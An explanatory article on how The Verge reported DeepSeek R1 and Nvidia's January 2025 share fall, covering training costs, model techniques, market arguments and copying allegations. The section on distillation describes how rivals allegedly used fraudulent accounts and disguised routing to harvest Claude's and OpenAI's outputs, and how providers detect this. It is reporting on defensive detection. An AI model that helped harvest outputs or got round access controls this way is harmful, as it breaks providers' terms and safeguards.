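# The Verge's coverage of DeepSeek R1 and the January 2025 market shock

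## What happened in January 2025, and how did The Verge report it?

The Verge is an American technology news site. Its editor-in-chief, Nilay Patel, hosts *Decoder*, a Verge podcast in the Vox Media Podcast Network. In the last week of January 2025, the site covered DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company whose new model, R1, appeared to match the best American models at a small fraction of the cost.

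DeepSeek is a Hangzhou company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, a Zhejiang University graduate, cofounded the fund in 2015. High-Flyer trades on mathematical models and came to use AI in its strategies. Fortune (2025), citing the Financial Times, reported that Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia chips in 2021 as a side project. High-Flyer built two computing clusters entirely out of Nvidia's A100 chips. Eduardo Baptista, citing a Reuters review of the fund's websites and social media accounts, reported that both were running long before Washington banned the export of A100s to China in September 2022.

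In April 2023 High-Flyer announced a research venture to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely meaning AI as capable as a human, and in July it spun the venture off as DeepSeek, which it funded entirely. ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with Liang from November 2024, called DeepSeek "the Chinese AI lab to watch" and said it had no plans to raise outside money, had little interest in commercial products and was committed to open-sourcing all its models. Few people were following the company, however, and Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, wrote that Liang, then 40, had been relatively unknown until the week before.

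### Models, chips and some terms

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that are used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. To train the model, the developer runs huge amounts of text through it and adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of predictions. Using the trained model to answer people is called inference. Both training and inference consist largely of simple arithmetic that a chip can do many times in parallel. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are good at this, and Nvidia makes most of the GPUs that AI companies buy.

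Even when a model is cheap to train, answering users still requires chips. Stratechery, Ben Thompson's newsletter on the technology business, pointed out that DeepSeek's public service required many GPUs beyond those used for training.

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, in December 2024. It then built R1, a reasoning model, on V3's base model. A reasoning model works through a problem in written steps before it answers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), the analyst Matt Sheehan credited OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with pioneering this approach in 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, was the main point of comparison for R1.

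DeepSeek relied on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, to turn V3 into R1. The model attempts a problem step by step, a scoring rule rewards good results, and training makes the steps that led to them more likely. The model therefore learns to reason without having to copy human-written worked solutions. Writing out the steps makes each answer longer, so a reasoning model tends to need more computation to answer than a model that replies at once.

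DeepSeek let anyone download, run and modify the parameters of both models, but it did not release the training data. Such models are usually called open-weight. The Verge generally called them "open source" and, at its most careful, "partially open source".

### From V3 to the market fall

DeepSeek previewed R1 on November 20, 2024, two months before the full release. V3 followed at Christmas, with a paper that described how the company had trained it and at what cost. Investors did not react, but AI researchers noticed. Kylie Robison, then The Verge's senior AI reporter, later recalled their surprise that a Chinese company had trained the model with so few resources.

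On January 10, 2025, DeepSeek put a free chatbot app in the Apple and Google app stores. It released R1 on January 20, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. Liang spent part of that day at a symposium with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, who had asked for comments on a draft of the government's annual report. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) traced the panic that followed to the R1 paper and to how much less R1 cost than o1. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the newspaper that "the price points freaked people out".

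On January 21, a day after R1's release, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared at the White House to present Stargate, a venture with SoftBank, Oracle and other partners that planned to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years. The case for Stargate was that progress in AI depends on enormous amounts of computing. R1 seemed to be evidence that it might not, and both stories stayed in the news for the rest of the month.

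Robison named two triggers on *Decoder* to explain why the market reacted a week after R1's release. First, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, told people at the World Economic Forum in Davos that R1 was on par with o1. Then, as Robison remembered it, The Wall Street Journal published a story about DeepSeek. This is a reporter's reconstruction, offered as opinion a few days after the event, but it fits the dates better than the idea that investors were responding to the release itself.

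By Monday, January 27, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. The Verge described the app's assistant as running on V3, so many of the new users were probably not using R1 by default.

DeepSeek's service had problems the same day. The Verge's *DeepSeek’s top-ranked AI app is restricting sign-ups due to ‘malicious attacks’* described several changes to the company's status page. The page first listed outages that kept people from logging in or registering. DeepSeek then posted a notice limiting registration to mainland Chinese phone numbers, but soon deleted that condition. In the final version, DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" for temporary limits on new accounts, while the sign-up page mentioned only that registration might be busy. The Verge's writer and several colleagues were able to register with Google and Apple accounts.

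DeepSeek gave no details of the attacks. A surge of new users would have caused much the same problems, and the article mentions that this had been the earlier explanation. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, saw the problems as a sign that DeepSeek didn't have enough GPUs to serve its users. An attack and a shortage could have happened at the same time.

Meanwhile, technology shares were falling. Nvidia closed down 17 percent. The Reuters Institute's *What DeepSeek may mean for the future of journalism and generative AI* put the loss at $589 billion and called it the largest one-day loss of value by any company in history.

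### The coverage

The Verge collected its articles and posts on a story page with a short introduction to DeepSeek. The page has 25 entries, from Nvidia's first public response on January 27, 2025 to a report about an upcoming model roughly a year later. Sixteen date from the week of the market fall.

Much of The Verge's coverage quickly relayed information from other sources. Eleven of the 25 entries credit or point to another news outlet, and about ten more start from public material, such as an earnings call, a speech or a research paper. The main pieces are grouped below.

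| Subject | Writer | Where the facts came from |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's response to DeepSeek | Emma Roth | Nvidia's statement to Bloomberg |
| Nvidia's fall | Richard Lawler | CNBC |
| OpenAI's suspicion that DeepSeek had used its models | Jess Weatherbed | Bloomberg |
| A rival claim to DeepSeek's trademark | Emma Roth | TechCrunch |
| DeepSeek's exposed database | Emma Roth | The security firm Wiz; Wired had the story first |
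| Mark Zuckerberg's view of DeepSeek | Alex Heath | Meta's earnings call |
| R1 on Microsoft's cloud service | Tom Warren | Microsoft |
| How Microsoft came to adopt R1 | Tom Warren | The Verge's own unnamed sources |
| Possible US limits on DeepSeek | Emma Roth | The Wall Street Journal |
| DeepSeek staff handing in their passports | Kylie Robison | The Information, from three unnamed sources |

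Most of the relayed posts clearly credit their original source, such as Bloomberg or The Information, but they add no independent support for its claims. The Verge, CNBC and a dozen other sites all carried the same figure for Nvidia's loss, which came from a single calculation. Stories that relay another outlet's anonymous sources, such as the one about passports, call for even more caution.

Warren's second article reports, citing unnamed people familiar with the work, that Microsoft's senior leadership, including chief executive Satya Nadella, had pushed engineers to test R1 and make it available to customers within about ten days. It is the only entry on the page that cites The Verge's own confidential sources. The article is about Microsoft, however, and none of the entries cites a source inside DeepSeek. Liang's words in The Verge came from an interview given elsewhere.

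The Verge's most ambitious written piece was the explainer *Why everyone is freaking out about DeepSeek*, which appeared within three days of the fall. Robison was evidently one of its writers, since on *Decoder* she mentioned an expert "we talked to in our story". The explainer mainly argues that American companies had persuaded investors that leadership in AI would go to whoever could spend the most on computing, but DeepSeek had apparently caught up after a final training run that cost $5.6 million. This made the large spending programs look wasteful and the share prices that depended on them, Nvidia's above all, look too high.

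The explainer also describes how DeepSeek saved computation. V3 uses a "mixture of experts", a design that runs only some parts of the model for any given query. DeepSeek divided those parts more finely than others had and made the communication between them more efficient. A second technique compresses what the model keeps in memory while it runs. Brundage told The Verge that V3 and its predecessor were basically the same sort of model as OpenAI's GPT-4, with cleverer engineering. To Brundage, the surprise was that DeepSeek had matched o1 within months, when the usual gap was more than a year.

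Oddly, the people interviewed for the article gave little support to its bolder claims. The Verge wrote that big technology companies now appeared to have "simply been lighting money on fire". But Leandro von Werra, head of research at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said that cheaper training would not reduce demand for GPUs, because anyone who could build a strong model at small scale would naturally go on to build a larger one. Brundage also expected companies to use more computing, and noted that reasoning models need many GPUs to run. Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks thought Nvidia's rapid growth was at risk, but not its existing revenue. These comments were calmer than the article's headline.

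Over the weekend before the market fell, von Werra's team began trying to reproduce R1 from DeepSeek's published recipe, which would show fairly soon whether the company's numbers were plausible. DeepSeek's openness made this check possible, and it was more useful to a skeptic than the opinions of rival executives.

The explainer argues and jokes, unlike the short posts, which report one development in two or three sentences and confine any attitude to a headline or photo caption. It calls investors "delusionally bullish", dismisses AGI as a sales pitch to raise capital, and uses DeepSeek's whale logo to describe the industry as full of Ahabs. The writers were as suspicious of OpenAI's claims as of DeepSeek's, which is reasonable, but it made them receptive to a story in which the big spenders had been foolish. They were also working fast. The article mistakenly calls V3 a reasoning model,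 which blurs the difference between V3 and R1; on *Decoder*, Robison correctly described V3 as a general-purpose model.

That episode, The Verge's *DeepSeek, Stargate, and the new AI arms race*, came out on January 30 and ran for 33 minutes. Patel narrated, and Robison provided the reporting and opinions. Patel presented DeepSeek and Stargate as rival visions of AI, one "scrappy and open source" and the other closed and expensive, and raised doubts about DeepSeek's costs, censorship and privacy at the outset. Robison was harsher about Stargate than about Nvidia. She considered Stargate's $500 billion a made-up number and read Nvidia's fall mainly as the correction of an overvalued stock. Within three days, then, Robison, one of the explainer's writers, had given a noticeably milder account of the market than the explainer had, drawing partly on the same interviews.

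The *Vergecast*, the site's general podcast, covered DeepSeek at the end of the week in *How DeepSeek crashed the AI party*. Patel and David Pierce discussed whether OpenAI and Anthropic, another leading American developer, should be nervous, and whether all the extra training amounted to much. The episode's page lists nine of The Verge's DeepSeek pieces as further reading. Judging by their titles, they cover the market, the app, a DeepSeek image model and the reactions of powerful Americans, but not the release of V3 or R1 itself. DeepSeek seems to have become a major story for The Verge, as for most general readers, when the shares fell.

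That week, Justine Calma also asked how more efficient models would affect data centers' electricity use, and Jay Peters reported Nvidia's claim that its new gaming chips ran DeepSeek's smaller models faster than anything else on a PC. In his article, *Nvidia says its new GPUs are the fastest for DeepSeek AI*, Peters thought Nvidia was rather missing the point, because DeepSeek's achievement was to suggest that developers might not need Nvidia's best chips.

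After that first week the pace dropped sharply, to nine entries on the running page in about a year. Those from February and March 2025 were largely about governments: a bill to keep DeepSeek off US federal devices, South Korea's removal of the app from local stores, and possible American restrictions on cloud access. In late May, Lawler covered an update to R1, citing DeepSeek's statement that the model was approaching the best from OpenAI and Google. Hayden Field then covered a paper in which Apple researchers found that reasoning models, including DeepSeek's, collapsed on puzzles beyond a certain complexity. Later, Robert Hart relayed a Bloomberg report that a successor able to carry out longer tasks would arrive by the end of 2025.

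The newest of the 25 entries dates from around the first anniversary of R1. It cites a report in The Information that DeepSeek's next flagship model, V4, might be weeks away and had outperformed American rivals at coding in the company's internal tests. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026.

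## Did R1 cost $5.6 million to train, and did that justify Nvidia's fall?

The $5.6 million figure is for training V3, the general-purpose model whose base version DeepSeek used to build R1. DeepSeek published it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a month before Nvidia's shares fell, as an estimate of the cost of renting the chips for one training run. The company did not disclose a cost for R1's own training until September 2025, when it gave a figure of about $294,000.

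### What DeepSeek counted

DeepSeek measured training in GPU hours (one chip running for one hour). It trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Each trillion took 180,000 GPU hours on H800s, Nvidia chips with reduced chip-to-chip bandwidth. All 14.8 trillion took 2.664 million GPU hours, or a little under two months on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Two shorter stages brought the total to 2.788 million, which DeepSeek multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

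The R1 figures come from a revised version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), and assume the same rental price. R1-Zero was an experimental predecessor that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone.

| Step | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
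| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making examples for fine-tuning R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The rental price is hypothetical, because DeepSeek used its own cluster. At $3 per GPU hour, the V3 run would have cost $8.4 million. Right after giving the total, DeepSeek warned that it left out earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out salaries, because it covers only chip time. It omits the training of an early R1-series model whose output was part of V3's fine-tuning data, since that training can hardly have fitted into 5,000 GPU hours. The R1 total leaves out the hours DeepSeek spent on A100 chips first trying the method on a smaller model.

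Stratechery's Ben Thompson thought DeepSeek's figure of 2.8 million GPU hours was believable, and put the burden of proof on those who doubted it. By his figures for the size of the job and the speed of the chips, training V3 would take about 0.7 million GPU hours if every H800 ran at its theoretical maximum. Chips run well below that in practice, so 2.8 million is a reasonable number. This calculation shows only that the figure is plausible, and cannot confirm how many hours DeepSeek used.

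### Where The Verge went wrong

The Verge's explainer was careful at first, referring to "one of its recent models" and a "final training run", but later said DeepSeek's team claimed to have spent $5.6 million on R1's final run. On The Verge's podcast *Decoder*, Nilay Patel also said DeepSeek claimed to have trained R1 for less than $6 million. DeepSeek had made no such claim. CTV News described the September figure as the company's first estimate of R1's training costs. The explainer also mislabeled V3 as a reasoning model, so its writers may have confused the two models. Stratechery had already correctly attributed the cost to V3 on the day of the crash.

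The mistake is small in dollars. V3 and R1 together cost $5.87 million, so "less than $6 million" is true of the pair. But the mix-up hid the fact that once DeepSeek had a strong base model, turning it into a rival to o1 took only about 5 percent more chip time.

The explainer's next claim, that $5.6 million was "a 95 percent cost reduction" from o1, is harder to defend because the explainer gave no training cost for o1. The number has two likely sources. One is the price of use, since R1 was roughly 95 percent cheaper than o1 at the two companies' published rates for developers. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* instead compared $5.6 million with the roughly $100 million that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had quoted for training a model, and got roughly 5 percent. The usage price seems the better match because it involves o1, but the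 explainer's wording doesn't settle it. Neither comparison shows that DeepSeek trained R1 for 95 percent less than OpenAI spent training o1.

DeepSeek's low prices don't necessarily mean its costs were low, either. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected that DeepSeek was serving users without a profit in order to win market share.

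### How DeepSeek saved computation

The largest saving in V3's training came from its mixture-of-experts design. Much of the network consists of small subnetworks, called experts. For each token, the model scores the experts and runs only the few that score highest, plus some shared ones that always run. V3 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on any one token, which gives it the capacity of a very large model with much less computation.

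The experts are on different chips, so if most tokens go to a few experts, some chips are overloaded while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on a simpler correction. After each training step, it slightly lowered the selection score of every overloaded expert and raised that of every underused one. This correction affects which experts run, but not how much weight their output receives.

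Latent attention mostly saves memory when the model is answering users. To predict the next token, a language model uses two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token in the conversation, and storing them all takes a lot of memory. V3 stores a much shorter compressed list for each token and computes the keys and values from it. Patel and colleagues put the reduction in memory at about 93 percent compared with standard attention. This helps explain DeepSeek's low prices more than it explains the $5.6 million training figure.

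DeepSeek also did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and time than longer ones. It had the chips exchange data while they were calculating, which mattered because the H800's connections are slow.

For R1, the saving lay in how DeepSeek graded the model's attempts. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and simple rules gave each answer a reward, *r*, for being correct and in the right format. DeepSeek then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

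advantage = (*r* − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The usual method needs a second network to estimate how well an answer should score. DeepSeek used the group's average instead, so it had one fewer large network to train.

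R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training. Its answers also grew much longer, so higher inference costs would offset some of the saving.

The description of R1 as "on par with o1" was fair for mathematics and competitive programming but too generous overall. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME, a mathematics exam, against 79.2 for o1, and the two were almost level at competitive programming. R1 trailed o1 by 71.5 to 75.7 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 30.1 to 47.0 on short factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was hard to use from China.

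### Cheap compared with what?

The Verge compared the $5.6 million with more than $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Amodei's range of $100 million to $1 billion. Creative Strategies pointed out that neither Altman nor Amodei had explained what their figures included. The comparison may therefore have been between the cost of a final training run and the cost of a whole project.

GPT-4 was also 21 months older than V3, having come out in March 2023. Patel and colleagues cited estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability was falling fourfold each year, and noted that Amodei thought the drop could be tenfold. At the lower rate, matching a $100 million model would cost about $9 million 21 months later. V3 cost less than that, but not by enough to suggest a break from the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024, was a closer rival and cost tens of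 millions of dollars to train, according to the same report. DeepSeek therefore had an advantage over its contemporaries, but a much smaller one than the comparison with GPT-4 suggests. On *Decoder*, Kylie Robison made a similar point when she called the falling costs a normal trajectory.

Patel and colleagues put DeepSeek's spending as a company at about $1.6 billion for servers, including more than $500 million for GPUs, and a further $944 million for running them. They compared the $6 million to a single item on a product's list of parts. Their totals rest on an estimate of DeepSeek's chip holdings, which others dispute, and the hedge fund High-Flyer shared the machines and used them for trading as well. The $1.6 billion gives an idea of what a competitor might need before it could make a $5.6 million run succeed, but it is not the cost of R1.

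The original R1 paper did not mention computation, and these authors suspected that DeepSeek kept quiet because the true amount would reveal more GPUs than the company admitted to having. That guess now looks weaker, because DeepSeek later released figures describing a job that ran on 512 H800s for less than two weeks. The figures are DeepSeek's own, but they went through peer review at *Nature*. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Elizabeth Gibney added R1's $294,000 to the roughly $6 million for the base model and found the total still well below the tens of millions that rival models are thought to have cost.

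### A loss of $589 billion

A company's market capitalization is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. Nvidia reported a profit of $31.9 billion, or $1.30 a share, for the quarter that ended in October 2025, which implies about 24.5 billion shares. A loss of $589 billion is therefore about $24 a share. Since the fall was 17 percent, the share price must have dropped from a little over $140 to a little under $120, and the company's value from about $3.5 trillion to $2.9 trillion. Investors had lowered the price they would pay for Nvidia's future profits, but the company lost no cash or orders that day.

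The timing suggests that the $5.6 million figure alone didn't cause Nvidia's fall. The Verge reported that Nvidia closed at $137.01 on December 27, two days after V3's release. Investors then had a month to read the cost figure, and the shares rose slightly over that month. R1 and the publicity around it were new in late January.

The Verge's explainer made the most direct case for Nvidia's fall. If DeepSeek could do more with fewer chips, other companies would learn to do the same, and the market for Nvidia's most advanced products would shrink. The explainer also cited two analysts who doubted the premise. Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein called it "categorically false" that China had "duplicated OpenAI for $5M", which is consistent with DeepSeek's own list of what its cost figure omits. Atif Malik of Citi questioned whether DeepSeek had really managed without advanced GPUs, which the cost tables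 cannot settle.

Nvidia's share price had risen almost tenfold in two years, which gave some support to Robison's view that the fall was a correction. Naveen Rao likewise called the drop "a necessary reaction" to optimistic growth forecasts.

Nvidia's defenders replied with the Jevons paradox, named after the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. Fortune and *Decoder* applied the idea to AI chips, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella invoked it in a late-night post as the sell-off began. The Verge also applied it to energy, arguing that cheaper training would not help the environment if companies put their savings into more computing, as Brundage and von Werra expected.

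The paradox does not always hold. If the price of an AI answer halves and people ask for 50 percent more answers, total spending falls by a quarter. If they ask for three times as many, it rises by half. The result depends on how much use grows when the price falls, and none of the people The Verge quoted estimated that.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made an argument that did not depend on the paradox. The Verge reported on *Decoder* that he called the market's reaction "woefully unjustified" because much of the planned spending was for inference, and a cheap training run does not reduce the number of people asking questions. DeepSeek's latent attention weakens this argument a little by lowering the cost of inference, but R1's long answers raise it.

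Some observers doubted that DeepSeek was the main cause of Nvidia's fall. In Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock*, Timothy B. Lee suggested that the rout had more to do with Donald Trump, who was threatening tariffs on foreign semiconductors that week, than with China. Other companies' share prices don't settle the question. If investors expected cheap AI, the firms that buy chips should have gained. Meta's shares did rise, but those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google, also large buyers, fell.

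### What happened to demand

The prediction that demand for Nvidia's chips would shrink has so far been wrong. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it, including $60.1 billion from the largest cloud companies, according to a summary of the results in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In three months, those companies paid Nvidia three-quarters of the $80 billion that Microsoft had planned to spend on AI in a whole year, a plan that sounded enormous in January 2025.

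DeepSeek's savings continued a steep decline in AI costs that had begun well before the company's models, though they looked like a break with the past. According to Patel and colleagues, the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, had fallen 1,200-fold by January 2025. They thought another fivefold drop by the end of the year should surprise nobody.

Sales rose as costs fell, as the Jevons paradox predicts. For example, if spending doubles in a year while the price of a given ability falls to a quarter, people are buying eight times as much. But we can't tell from the figures whether lower prices caused the growth, because models also became far more capable over the same period and companies were racing one another to build data centers. Chip sales might have doubled even if prices hadn't fallen. There is better evidence of cause from January 2025, when Patel and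 colleagues saw DeepSeek's models already pushing up prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. Even they thought the paradox was overhyped, though closer to the truth than the idea of a glut.

Robison's claim that Nvidia was obviously overvalued has held up poorly too. By late 2026 the company was earning $65.3 billion a quarter. Its value just before the fall, about $3.5 trillion, was only about 13 times those earnings annualized, which is modest for a company growing so fast. But investors in January 2025 had to allow for the possibility that demand would collapse, and the fact that it didn't doesn't prove they gave the risk too much weight. Stratechery's view at the time was that Nvidia would be fine but that its share price had not allowed for this uncertainty. That is still a reasonable defense of some fall, though not necessarily one of 17 percent.

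Nvidia's share price in late 2026 is a poor guide to whether the January 2025 fall was justified. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Shares Tumble 13% After CEO Jensen Huang Resigns* (2026) reported that a scandal involving Huang, the chief executive, cut the company's value by about $800 billion in a week in November. His return then added nearly $1 trillion in a day, according to The News International's *Nvidia shares slide 16% as bets on Jensen Huang’s departure rise* (2026), but most of that gain soon disappeared. By December 4 the shares had lost all their gains since June 2025, as Tangermann noted in *Nvidia Stock Slaughtered After Jensen Huang’s Disastrous Testimony* (2026), although quarterly revenue had doubled in the past year.

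## How well founded were the charges of copying, poor security and censorship?

DeepSeek did leave a database of users' chats open to anyone on the internet, and its app did refuse to discuss subjects that the Chinese government censors. The charge that it had copied OpenAI's models was harder to judge in January 2025, because OpenAI did not release its evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic made more detailed accusations a year later, but those accusations don't establish how DeepSeek trained R1.

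### Copying through a paid interface

OpenAI sells access to its models through an application programming interface (API). A developer's program sends a prompt, and OpenAI's computers run the model and return the answer for a small fee. The developer never receives the model's parameters but can keep the answers. Training another model on those answers is called distillation.

Suppose a developer sends a million questions and stores the replies. The developer then trains a weaker model, the student, to reproduce what the stronger model, the teacher, wrote. For each reply, training reduces this quantity:

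loss = −Σ ln *p*(token)

Here *p* is the probability the student assigned to each token of the teacher's reply, given the question and the tokens before it. A token assigned a probability of 10 percent adds 2.3 to the loss, and one assigned 50 percent adds 0.7. As the loss falls, the student's replies become more like the teacher's.

The teacher model can also score the student's own answers for reinforcement learning. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters described this form of distillation in February 2026.

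Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledged that AI labs routinely distill their own large models into small, cheap ones. But OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing models, AIN (2025) reported. Without this rule, a rival could get much of what OpenAI had spent years developing for the price of the queries, and then undercut it. A source close to OpenAI, quoted in MacRumors' *OpenAI Alleges DeepSeek Used Its Models for AI Training* (2025), objected to customers taking output "out of the platform" to create a model for their own purposes.

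### What OpenAI had in January 2025

The Verge covered the accusation of copying in Jess Weatherbed's *OpenAI has evidence that its models helped train China’s DeepSeek*, which combined two other outlets' reporting. Bloomberg's sources said Microsoft's security researchers saw large amounts of data leaving through OpenAI developer accounts in late 2024. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found evidence linking DeepSeek to distillation. Weatherbed noted that OpenAI gave no details of the evidence.

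The headline made a stronger claim than the reporting supported. In the first sentence, Weatherbed wrote only that OpenAI "suspects" DeepSeek. The Financial Times, as excerpted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI says it has evidence China’s DeepSeek used its model*, reported that OpenAI had seen "some evidence" of distillation, which it suspected came from DeepSeek. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* (2025) was even more cautious. It reported that Microsoft's researchers believed the people taking the data "may be linked to DeepSeek", and that OpenAI was "reviewing indications" that DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled" its models.

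Weatherbed left out one of those qualifications, writing that the company believed the accounts "are affiliated with DeepSeek". Tom Warren, who covers Microsoft for The Verge, included it the same week in *Microsoft makes DeepSeek’s R1 model available on Azure AI and GitHub*, writing that the activity "may have been connected to DeepSeek".

Even if Microsoft had identified the right people, its finding would show only that they collected a lot of OpenAI's output, not that DeepSeek trained R1 on it or that R1 would have been noticeably worse without it. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, told Fox News that there was "substantial evidence" of distillation but, as Bloomberg pointed out, didn't say what it was.

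Weatherbed also called the situation "rich with irony", because OpenAI had built its GPT models by taking text from the whole web without consent. This is a fair objection to OpenAI's sense of grievance, but it doesn't affect whether DeepSeek broke the rules. The cases also differ legally, because OpenAI's customers accept its terms when they open an account. Most of the people whose writing OpenAI used had no contract with it, so their complaint is mainly about copyright.

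Politicians and their advisers later treated the suspicion as fact. In February 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House select committee on China, said Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek", according to the Taipei Times (2026). In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood said DeepSeek had used a distillation attack to create R1, and added that DeepSeek had described using external data to improve the model. However, that data could have come from sources other than OpenAI.

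### The Llama mistake

The Verge also made a mistake about R1's origins, reporting in its explainer that DeepSeek had used Llama, Meta's open-weight model, "as a foundation". DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of its own V3, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) state in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the R1 paper as published in *Nature*. The Llama claim also conflicts with the explainer's cost figure, since DeepSeek would hardly have needed to spend $5.6 million on training V3 if it had started from Llama.

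The mix-up probably came from six smaller models that DeepSeek released along with R1. They have between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and DeepSeek made them by training existing open models on R1's output. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, four were based on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two on Llama. R1 was therefore the source of the training data, and Llama was one of the models trained on it. DeepSeek did this openly, with models that their makers had released for others to use.

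### Did R1 need OpenAI's answers?

Before the market fell, users had noticed that DeepSeek's model sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. Someone quoted in Value the Markets' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* thought the most likely reason was that DeepSeek had put millions of ChatGPT conversations directly into its training data.

V3 could have learned to call itself ChatGPT from ordinary web pages. By the time DeepSeek released it, people had been posting ChatGPT's answers online for two years. A developer that uses those pages trains its model in the same way, and on the same kind of text, as one that buys the answers from OpenAI. Either model may call itself ChatGPT, so the mistake is weak evidence of deliberate copying.

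Scientific American reported in September 2025 that when *Nature*'s referees reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that the base model, which was trained on the web, would have taken in any AI-written text already there. Their denial covers worked reasoning but not necessarily other OpenAI output, such as ordinary chat answers. DeepSeek has released samples of its data but not the full training set, so outsiders can't verify the denial.

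Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, couldn't be completely sure that R1 had not been trained on OpenAI's examples, but thought other labs' replications showed that DeepSeek's recipe probably worked without those examples.

R1-Zero, R1's experimental predecessor, is also evidence against the copying charge, because Guo and colleagues gave it no worked solutions to imitate during reinforcement learning. It still came within two points of R1 on the AIME mathematics exam and beat R1 on the graduate-level science questions, 75.8 to 71.5. Copied reasoning therefore can't have added much to R1's scores on these tests unless it was already in the base model. That remains possible, because less is known about the base model's training data than about any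 other part of R1's training.

### The accusations of February 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House select committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models. According to Seetharaman and Arámburo, OpenAI alleged that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had been used to bypass its access restrictions, including through third-party routers that hid where requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the output of American models automatically. The Taipei Times reported that OpenAI also described networks of unauthorized resellers. Neither report gives the number of accounts or queries involved. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

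Anthropic did publish numbers eleven days later. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
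| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents |

Fortune (2026) described this as an allegation that the companies had violated corporate law. But the allegation in the statement it quoted was that they had breached Anthropic's terms of service and regional restrictions, since Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

Anthropic described how a seller's records of who asked for answers, and how, can distinguish deliberate distillation from stray AI text on the web. Ordinary customers ask about many different things, while a distiller sends tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, through many accounts, all aimed at an ability worth training into a model. Anthropic reported that the DeepSeek accounts had synchronized traffic, identical patterns of use and shared payment methods, and that data attached to the requests led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. Some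 of their prompts gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have produced it. Someone who just wanted an answer would have little reason to ask for this, but the responses would be useful as examples for training a reasoning model.

If Anthropic's description is accurate, DeepSeek was distilling Claude on purpose. But Anthropic did not publish its records or give dates for DeepSeek's campaign. It also competes with DeepSeek and used the same post to argue for export controls. The accusation makes the earlier suspicion that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models more believable, but it does not show that DeepSeek distilled another company's model before January 2025.

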